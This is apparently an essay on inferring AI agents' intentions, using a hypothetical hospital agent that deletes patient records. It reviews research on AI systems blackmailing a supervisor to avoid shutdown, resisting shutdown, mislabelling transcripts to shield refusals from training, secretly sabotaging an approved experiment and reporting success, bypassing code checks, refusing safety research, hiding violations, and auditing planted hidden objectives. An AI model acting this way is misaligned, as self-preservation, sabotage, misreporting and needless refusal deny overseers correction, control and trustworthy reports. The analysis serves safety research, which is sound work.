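Some philosophers deny that even people's intentions are inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Thompson's view, which builds on Elizabeth Anscombe's, that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. It also describes a problem for this view. Someone who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn doesn't seem to be on the way to taking the shortest route, and the natural explanation of their steps refers to what they had in mind. Even if Thompson is right, the experiments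 in the table would still be worth running, because they would give evidence about what the agent is in the middle of doing, such as ending a charge or getting rid of records.

### Playing a part

Language models learn from text by and about a huge number of people and can write in the voice of any of them. Someone could argue that when the hospital's agent destroys the records, the goal belongs to a character, perhaps a ruthless cost-cutter, and the model is only working out what that character would do next. On this view, the model doesn't share the character's goal, just as an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't intend to kill anyone.

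The actor, though, puts nothing in the cup, while the agent's command destroys real records. If the character's aim determines which commands the model issues, that aim has the causal role of a goal for as long as the performance lasts. The comparison does suggest that the aim could be fragile. If it belongs to a character, it should disappear when researchers change the parts of the prompt that call for that character but leave the bill and the records unchanged. An aim that training had built into the model more deeply should survive the change.

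The excuse that a model is only playing a part works only when the model takes the whole situation for fiction, or for a test with invented data. Such a model doesn't expect any real patient to lose anything, so if it is wrong and a patient does, the loss is an accident. Researchers would have to check separately whether the model represents the records as real.

### Wrong labels

A feature's label is a researcher's guess about what a pattern in the activations represents. The pattern labelled "loss of patient records" might respond to any irreversible command, or to medical vocabulary. Richens and colleagues point out that methods for finding a world model in activations usually rely on some labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. They also see a risk of circularity. Researchers who establish that a network has a causal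 model by altering that model and checking that the network responds sensibly come close to assuming what they set out to show.

The table gives some protection, because a hypothesis has to match every entry in a column. Suppose the feature really stands for deleting things in general, and interfering with it stops the agent from deleting. The agent would then stop deleting under all three interventions, which fits none of the versions.

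A feature that does nothing is a more serious problem, because the agent would keep deleting records no matter how researchers changed the feature, and that is also the pattern for version A. A failed experiment would therefore look like evidence that the harm was a side effect. Before accepting this result, researchers should show that the same intervention changes something it ought to change. For example, when they suppress the feature for the expected loss, the agent should start to answer that the records will survive. That answer would show that the intervention affected something connected with the loss, although the agent might use one representation to answer questions and another to choose commands.

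### How finely a network divides events

The closeness problem also arises for features inside a model. A network might have one feature for "the archive finds no copy" and another for "the patients' medical histories are gone". Suppressing the first would stop the version B agent, but suppressing the second might not. If it didn't, then on a narrow reading of intention, the agent intended to empty the archive and merely foresaw what would happen to the patients.

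Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner faced the same difficulty when they had to choose whether to treat being hit by a trolley and being killed by it as one variable or two. Looking inside the network seems to offer a solution, because the agent's own features could determine how to divide the events. *Hyperintensional Intention* gives some support to the idea that such divisions matter, because it distinguishes equivalent outcomes by their subject matter. For example, a question about an archive's billing has a different subject from a question about a patient's treatment, even if both depend on the same missing files.

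But researchers' choices determine part of the division. As Richens and colleagues note, a probe tests for a set of states that someone chose in advance. Other methods find features without labels, but someone still has to decide how many to look for. Even if the two descriptions do have separate features, this shows only what the agent's plan depended on. A hospital could reasonably say that an agent that plans to leave no copy of a patient's history anywhere has planned the patient's loss, much as FitzPatrick says that blowing a man to pieces is one way of killing him.

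A test in which the agent could empty the archive without destroying the records would be more informative. The hospital could offer to keep a sealed copy that the archive doesn't count, if the agent does a little extra work. An agent that accepts shows that it needed only the empty archive and that it gives the patients some weight. An agent that refuses may want the records lost, or may just not think they are worth the effort. Making the copy automatic, with no work for the agent, would separate those two explanations, because only an agent that wanted the loss would make an effort to prevent the copy.

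### Harm from habit

Training might also produce an agent that deletes records without representing their loss. Suppose the agent scored highly in training for emptying databases, and the largest volume always held the database. It might learn to delete the largest volume whenever somebody mentions costs, like the game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of the level and ignored the coin.

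Such an agent has no expectation of loss, so it would keep deleting no matter how researchers tried to alter that expectation. It would therefore match version A in every row of the table except the first. Detecting foresight can't establish a goal, but here it distinguishes a habit from a foreseen side effect. If the agent represents the loss but the representation doesn't affect its behavior, changing the situation can still help distinguish the two. With no bill to cut, a version A agent has no reason to delete anything, but a passing remark about costs might still set off the habit.

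A habit can also resemble version C, because both can lead to deletions that save nothing. Moving the records should distinguish them. If the hospital transferred the records to a small volume and filled the largest one with old log files, an agent acting from habit would delete the logs, while the version C agent would still target the records.

Ashton holds that an agent can intend only what it is aware of, or could be aware of. The second part of that condition applies to many language models. If asked, the hospital's agent might correctly say what happens to the files on a deleted volume, yet never have used that knowledge while it was cutting the bill. It could have been aware of the loss, so it meets Ashton's condition, but the loss played no part in its choice of command. A prosecutor could investigate the agent, or more likely the people who deployed it, for carelessness, but a search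 for a goal of destroying records would find only a rule about large volumes.

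## What do behaviour and written reasoning show about a model's aims?

The hospital can learn something about its agent's aims without looking at activations. It can change the billing, the backups or the instructions and run the agent again. It can also read what the agent wrote before issuing the command. Researchers have used both methods on models that chose to cause harm, mostly in simulated workplaces.

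### Blackmail

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The experiment comes from the study *Agentic Misalignment*. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that the study found models from across the industry taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the deadliest scenario, in which an executive is stuck in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the model often doesn't report the emergency. The study's own researchers called that situation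 "highly improbable".

If the models acted for the reasons the scenarios supplied, coercing the supervisor was a means of staying in operation. Staying in operation was often itself a means to a goal in the model's instructions, such as serving American interests. Revealing the affair was not a means, because the plan worked only if the supervisor gave in, in which case the affair would stay secret. The executive's death was a means if the model expected it to prevent the model's replacement. Espionage is harder to classify. If a model leaks documents because the recipient will use them to advance the model's goal, it needs the recipient to have them, but the damage to the company may be only a side effect.

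The 2025 study also included a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system had the same priorities as the model. A model that wanted to survive only to get its work done would have had no reason to resist, since its successor would do the work. Most models still resorted to blackmail, but this doesn't establish that they valued survival for its own sake. Some wrote that they couldn't verify the assurance about the successor, and others reasoned that losing them must be bad for the company. Letting the model watch its successor do the job well would be a better test, because the model would have more reason to believe the assurance.

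A cue in the prompt explains part of the result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.1. When they removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation "implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals", the blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. This suggests that the behaviour would be much rarer where nobody gives that instruction. The threats are still deliberate, since someone who thinks of blackmail only after a friend's prompting still intends it. To find out whether the mention of goals matters or just the instruction to reflect, researchers could instead ask the model to consider what its situation implies for its colleagues.

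*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) investigated the models' stated motives by rerunning the scenario on four open models. For each model, the researchers collected 20 stretches of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut the text off just before each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. Models often repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer appeared.

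Sentences declaring that the model's survival came first were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing within four attempts. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, a change from 50 to 54 per cent is a divergence of about 0.003. Removing sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect.

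Macar and colleagues think this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. It does show that the model's statements about its survival don't drive the blackmail, but the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could have kept responding to them without ever writing that its survival mattered. Removing the planned shutdown from the emails but leaving in the affair would test the motive itself.

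The blackmail rate is also a poor measure of the strength of a model's aim, because it depends on how the researchers present the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager found that a fictional setting made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct more likely to refuse, while it was more likely to take harmful actions when it responded with a tool call instead of free text. It acted less often when it had to discover more of the conflict for itself. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

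### Avoiding shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to request each new one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

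Instructing the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

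Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, since the user wanted them to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
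| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates the resistance, because a run counted as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately. The other 93 per cent includes runs in which Gemini tried to save its work or submit its answers early. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each, whether or not the prompt mentioned their replacement.

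The last row of the table is the most informative about aims. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once the work was finished, as we would expect if avoiding shutdown was a means of finishing the problems. A model that valued survival as an end should have resisted in the last two versions as well, unless it valued obedience more or didn't believe the threat.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the risk as one of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm. This slightly overstates the case, because a model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish its task does intend to prevent the shutdown, even if it has misunderstood the user's priorities. Like the agent that deletes discharged patients' records because it thinks the hospital asked for this, it acts deliberately because of an error about the task. Clearer instructions can correct the error, but they may not help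 with the next unanticipated conflict.

Gemini may also have misunderstood its situation. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but 89 per cent of the remaining failures included this possibility. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle doesn't expect anyone to lose control of a real system. Putting an ordinary maintenance notice in the middle of a long office task would make a model less likely to think the notice was part of a puzzle.

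Thorstad adds that the original study used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that after the first clarification, most of the problem came from one model out of thirteen. The experiments are better evidence about how models rank conflicting instructions than about whether they would cause serious harm to avoid being shut down.

### Taking away the benefit

An agent can use a harm as a means only if it expects the harm to help achieve its aim. Researchers can therefore make the harm useless and see whether the agent still causes it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*, as part of a larger experiment with 628,653 runs. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features of the situation independently. In one setting, an assistant selected messages for a chief executive and could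 suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the AI.

The models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose. A conflict between the AI's goals and people's goals mattered much more. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, and may have been responding to whatever stood out in the story. A model might suppress the message because threatened AIs in fiction do such things, which would make the act more like a habit than a means to an end.

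They are cautious about this because the conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while the facts about whether the act would work were easier to miss. They also did not systematically check what the models believed about those facts. In some cases, the effect of goal conflict could also have an innocent explanation. Several recent Claude models almost never withheld a requested email about buying computer chips unless there was a conflict. When there was, they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything, which may be sensible caution.

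Järviniemi and colleagues also reduced a selection bias by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of features and models. The bias arises when researchers keep adjusting a scenario in which the AI is under threat until a model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become less common even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they had selected a scenario with an unusually high rate of misbehaviour.

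In a more recent experiment, consequences made a large difference. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt included a warning that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In the reversed version, the warning applied to transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, and everything else stayed the same.

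Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls in the standard version, and in 3.3 per cent in the reversed version. The false label was therefore a means of protecting the refusals. If Opus 4.8 had given false labels for their own sake, reversing the consequence would not have made them less frequent. The version B agent would likewise leave the records alone if losing them raised the bill. Both prompts mention training, so a simple response to that mention can't explain the change either.

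Claude Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 85.6 per cent to 16.7 per cent in the reversed version. The false labels that remained would have worked against the refusals, so they can't have had the same purpose. When Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about consequences, the rate was 27.8 per cent. The reasoning they inspected from those runs tended to treat a justified refusal as compliance with some higher rule, which looks like a misunderstanding of the question.

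With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview's rate in the standard version fell to 6.7 per cent, but the model also declined to give a usable label in about three-quarters of calls. Opus 4.8 gave the false label 16.7 per cent of the time even with the original definition and an explicit option to decline. A forced choice can't explain those answers, because the model was allowed to decline.

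Lynch and colleagues chose the 18 transcripts because the transcripts involved values that Claude models often defend, so the lower rates they found for other developers' models don't show that those models are more honest in general. Their first measurement for Opus 4.8 was only 50 per cent, because many runs hit their text limit before reaching an answer. Jaipersaud and Creager describe the same problem, where the rate of harm is low because models didn't finish deciding.

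The experiment also doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead the researchers. To protect the refusals, it only needed the training system to act on the false label. If the model could also give its true assessment in a separate field that didn't affect training, it would have no reason to lie there if its only aim was to protect the refusals.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Models sometimes write down the kind of plan these experiments are designed to detect. In one run, Mythos Preview noted that the literal answer was "non-compliant", reasoned that giving it would teach future models not to refuse, and gave the other label. If a model mentions a harm before acting, that is evidence that it foresaw the harm, and also that the harm is a means if the model describes it as a way to get something else. Such text is more useful than the PocketOS agent's apology because it comes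 before the action and can influence it.

In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment that the team had approved. It secretly made the experiment ineffective and then reported a successful run. It had written beforehand that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it needed to intervene "subtly". By this account, concealment was a means of preventing a restart. Researchers could test this by making a restart impossible. An agent with that motive would then have less reason to hide what it had done.

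Gemini intervened in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the intervention in 11. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It concealed its intervention in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that suspicion of a test caused the sabotage. The results don't rule that out either, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. A better comparison would use tasks that the model couldn't distinguish from its ordinary work, with safeguards to prevent real damage.

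A written reason can be irrelevant to what a model does, as the declarations about survival were in the blackmail experiments. Written reasoning can also leave out things that affect the answer, according to earlier work cited by Macar and colleagues, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and others (2025). For example, a hint in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

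To investigate how this happens, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 40 questions with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Each hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its opening sentences after the same question, with the hint removed, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

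The more of the original text they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint seems to have influenced many small decisions, such as which facts to recall. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint. Similarly, a version B agent might never write that losing the records will lower the bill, but spend less effort looking for reasons to keep them.

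*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews later work, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, meaning how much a reader can learn from the text. Reasoning can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

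A model may therefore leave a harm out of its written reasoning for several reasons. Suppose the hospital agent writes only "this volume is expensive, so delete it". It may not have known about the records, it may have known and considered them irrelevant, or it may have been counting on their loss. The first explanation could be tested by adding a sentence to the billing page saying that the volume holds the only copy of the records. If the agent deletes the volume just as often, ignorance probably wasn't the reason. Telling the other two explanations apart requires changing whether the loss of the records saves money.

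Another of Lynch and colleagues' cases shows why that first test matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was helping a fictional founder close his company. At his request, it changed a financial record so that a suspicious $35,000 payment to him no longer appeared. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a separate run of the same scenario, it recognised that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The second run shows that GPT-5.5 could understand the problem, but not that it did so in the first run.

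Written reasoning is more helpful for identifying simple slips. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses it as an imperfect way to distinguish harmful plans from general mistakes by agents that operate a computer. If an agent writes that the user wants to keep a file and then clicks Delete instead of Save, that reasoning is good evidence of an error. A dishonest agent could write the same thing, but it would probably make the slip only when deletion helped it.

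It may also be better to ask a model what would have changed its behaviour than to ask why it did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained two models to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would change their behaviour. After training on thousands of behaviours, the models were also better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which the training had not included. The hospital could ask its agent whether it would still have deleted the volume if another copy had existed, then create the copy and find out. Such answers are much easier to check than a statement of motive.

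### Shortcuts and destructive commands

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. It uses Shah and colleagues' distinction between knowing misalignment and mistakes. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's reasoning to find possible explanations, then changing the environment to test them.

One of its subjects was Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change. The check found many old errors, which blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote that fixing them would be a lot of work.

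The researchers tested this explanation by reducing the number of errors, and the workarounds became steadily less common as they did so. When they asked Kimi what someone else should do in that situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the instructions. By the definitions used for the hospital, Kimi aimed to avoid effort, and the remaining errors were a foreseen side effect. If the errors had vanished without any work, the workaround would have had no purpose.

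*Model Incrimination* also looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. The researchers let Kimi choose how broad a review of its work would be, expecting a model with something to hide to prefer a narrow one. Kimi didn't choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. But it might have recognised the test, failed to see that a narrow review could protect it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The paper therefore treats this result as inconclusive.

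Another of the ten cases, also involving Kimi, looks more like a failure of attention. The researchers asked it to improve another model's general ability at maths, and it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into its solution. When they made it state after each turn whether it risked doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement. However, having to report on this risk may also have warned Kimi against the behaviour, so researchers should run a control in which it reports after each turn on something unrelated.

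AI companies now investigate some of these behaviours before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the cards for two Claude models, which attribute suspicious behaviour to the model misreading the situation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers inserted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic, apparently because it took the claims for an attack it should ignore. Anthropic also suggested that Opus 4.6 may have refused some safety research because it mistook the requests for attempts to get round its safeguards.

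The behaviour described in the card for Mythos Preview is closer to the hospital case. Anthropic investigated overly aggressive actions that users would not have approved of, and found that the model's drive to complete users' goals seemed to outweigh the risks of its actions. This fits version A, in which the agent does not aim at the damage but gives it too little weight. Anthropic similarly found that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

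Such actions have become less common in some tests. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of one set of coding tests, against 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. The evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's response in these tests, so the rates don't show how often it would start such actions by itself. Monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its outputs. Anthropic rated Opus 4.8 as better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

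Explanations in system cards often depend on an experiment that nobody has run. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. Similarly, calling the hospital's agent merely overzealous implies that it would have left the records alone if there had been no bill to cut. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that vague concepts and weak causal tests lead researchers to read too much into models' behaviour. That criticism applies equally to reassuring and alarming explanations.

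Investigators must also establish what the agents believed, which can differ from the facts. LaNeave describes a 2026 investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt into a group of agents that broke a rule and then worked together to hide the violation. The agents feared that a check would expose them, but no such check existed. Concealment could still be a means of avoiding detection, just as an agent that wrongly believes a compliance archive exists can destroy records as a means of shutting the archive down. Investigators who looked only at the real system would have found nothing for the agents to gain by hiding the violation.

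## What has been found inside brains and neural networks?

In one laboratory task, researchers inferred part of a person's mens rea from brain scans. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) scanned 40 people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint.

On each trial, a participant saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband. The instructions called it "valuable content" to avoid putting off people who dislike breaking the law. Participants who agreed to carry a suitcase would get one at random, so they knew they would be carrying the contraband when there was one suitcase, but knew only of a one-in-five risk when there were five. These two situations represent knowledge and recklessness in the Model Penal Code. Participants also saw how likely the guards were to search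 them, half of them before seeing the suitcases and half afterwards.

The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They analyzed scans from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only trials in which the person agreed to carry one. Their classifier was a weighted sum of activity in many small regions of the brain, much like a probe on a neural network, and they tested it on scans held back from training. The table shows how often it correctly distinguished knowledge from each level of risk.

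| Risk compared with certainty | Search risk shown first | Suitcases shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 32% |
| 1 in 3 | 80% | 35% |
| 1 in 4 | 76% | 34% |
| 1 in 5 | 71% | 32% |

For the one-in-five risk in the first group, only 1 in 200 classifiers fitted to shuffled labels did as well. The result for the one-in-two risk was not significantly better than chance, so the boundary may be less clear when a risk is high. In the second group, the method failed completely, although participants saw the same pictures. Vilares and colleagues reasonably conclude that the first classifier was not just detecting the number of suitcases. They suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks, but they did not test this.

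The study concerns the distinction between knowledge and recklessness, not the one between purpose and knowledge. Even a perfect version of this classifier would therefore label human administrators in versions A, B and C of the hospital case all as knowing. The researchers chose this distinction partly because people find it hard to apply. In an earlier study by Shen and others, people who read crime stories confused knowing with reckless offenders about 45 per cent of the time, but were quite good at recognising intentional ones.

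A brain-scanning study of purpose would need a different task. Researchers could pay some participants for each suitcase they delivered and others only for delivering contraband. Every participant would see a single suitcase and know it held contraband, but only the second group would be carrying the contraband as a means of earning the money.

Even then, the method would be little use in a trial. It needs a scan from the time of the act, and nobody knows whether a later scan could recover the same information. The classifier also had only two categories, and the same brain pattern could appear in situations that have nothing to do with crime. The researchers also relied on common sense to label the data it learned from. They could say that a participant with one suitcase knew about the contraband because anyone would. They call it "absurd" to suggest reducing the assessment of a defendant's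 mental state to the classification of brain data.

The first of these problems doesn't apply to an AI model. If the hospital's provider has kept the model's weights and the exact text the agent read and wrote, researchers can rerun the computation and recover nearly the same activations. They would still need to know which patterns to look for.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes represents where a sentence is going, even though it writes one fragment of text at a time. They trained a more readable substitute that imitates much of the model's computation with 30 million features. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

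For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the tracing suggested that it gets there partly through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that the intermediate idea affected the answer. Researchers would need to make a similar swap to change what the hospital's agent believes about the cause of the bill.

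In the main planning experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the rabbit features there made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed earlier words in the line. The word "like", for instance, depended partly on the plan to end with "rabbit". Injecting a feature for "green" could also change the ending, but only at the line break.

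The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They don't give a rate without the injection, but few poems about moonlight or bookshelves would end in "rabbit" by chance. In one example, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

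So a language model can represent an outcome before it begins to write, and choose earlier words because they lead there. Those words are means to an end, although the end is only a rhyme. This finding makes it more plausible that a model could choose commands because they lead to the loss of some records, but a plan for one line of verse is much shorter than a plan for an afternoon's work on a cloud account. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

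The researchers also did not compare the model's aim with a side effect. For example, ending a line with "rabbit" puts an animal in the poem, but they did not test whether the model expected this effect or whether this effect influenced its choice of word.

Another of their examples gives a reason to look inside a model instead of asking it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum while others computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrongly said it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. There is no obvious reason to expect a model to describe its motives more accurately than its arithmetic.

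### Planning a route

The clearest evidence of a network using predicted outcomes comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play from rewards. Its designers had not given it an explicit model of how the game works.

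The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than similar probes trained on the board alone, so they were not simply computing the solution from the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting. In some levels, the agent seemed to begin with an obvious route and replace it when it turned out to be blocked.

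To test whether these routes affected the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the next step. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made equally large changes using random probes. They tried each of the agent's three layers in turn.

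| | Intended change | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route, layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's own route, layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route, layer 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route, layer 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random changes also sometimes sent the agent the long way, and their success rates varied widely from one random probe to another. In layer 3, though, the difference is too large to be explained by general disruption, and the agent still solved the puzzle, which a damaged agent would be unlikely to do.

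Bush and colleagues therefore provide all three parts of the evidence that the hospital would want about its agent. Their game-playing agent formed routes before it moved, followed them, and moved as predicted when researchers altered them. However, the network was small, and the researchers knew all the rules of its world and what the agent was trying to achieve. The probes showed what the agent was going to do, but they didn't distinguish the pushes it needed from any side effects of those pushes.

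A modified game could test that separation. Suppose the board contained a vase, and the agent lost a few points whenever the vase broke. In some levels, the vase would be in the way and break as the agent passed. In others, breaking the vase would open a gate. Researchers could suppress the activations that encode the expected breakage. An agent heading for the gate should look for another route, since it would no longer expect the gate to open, while an agent that was only passing the vase should keep to its route.

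### Looking for an aim that someone planted

Researchers don't usually know what aims a real language model has, so they cannot check whether they have found the right one. One solution is to plant an aim and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others gave a language model a hidden objective that involved seeking a high reward score in ways its trainers didn't want, then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators identified the objective. It contrasts this with a later game by Taylor and others, in which investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

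Human investigators can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become attached to it. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained a model either on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour, a technique inspired by Marks and others, or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess.

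The investigating agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best addition was a tool that needs no access to activations. It used another model to write many openings for the target model to complete as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

Tools that use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. In one favourable case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with features and 1 of 16 without them, but it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only generated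 text.

Some failures had little to do with whether evidence was available. In models that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent investigating them kept asking general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. An investigator who steered the hospital's agent in this way might well get a confession, even in version A.

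These games are likely to make the search look easier than it would be for an aim that no one planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others, according to which training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations. A goal like the one in version C might grow out of thousands of unrelated exercises and leave no such trace. The method of planting a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour were the easiest to investigate, and the most successful tool prompted models for the same kind of text as those descriptions. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same.

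An investigator in these games also knows that there is something to find, and wins by naming it. "Deletes patient records when asked to save money" would count as a correct answer for either version A or version B of the hospital's agent, so a high score wouldn't show that the tools could tell the two versions apart.

### Features active during destructive acts

Anthropic investigated behaviours that nobody had planted in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card describes several tools for doing this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features. Steering adds or subtracts a feature's pattern in the activations while the model runs. An activation verbalizer is a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions can get details wrong, so Anthropic gives weight mainly to ideas that keep recurring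 in them. Some of the descriptions are in the first person, but they are another model's summaries and should not be read as the investigated model's own thoughts.

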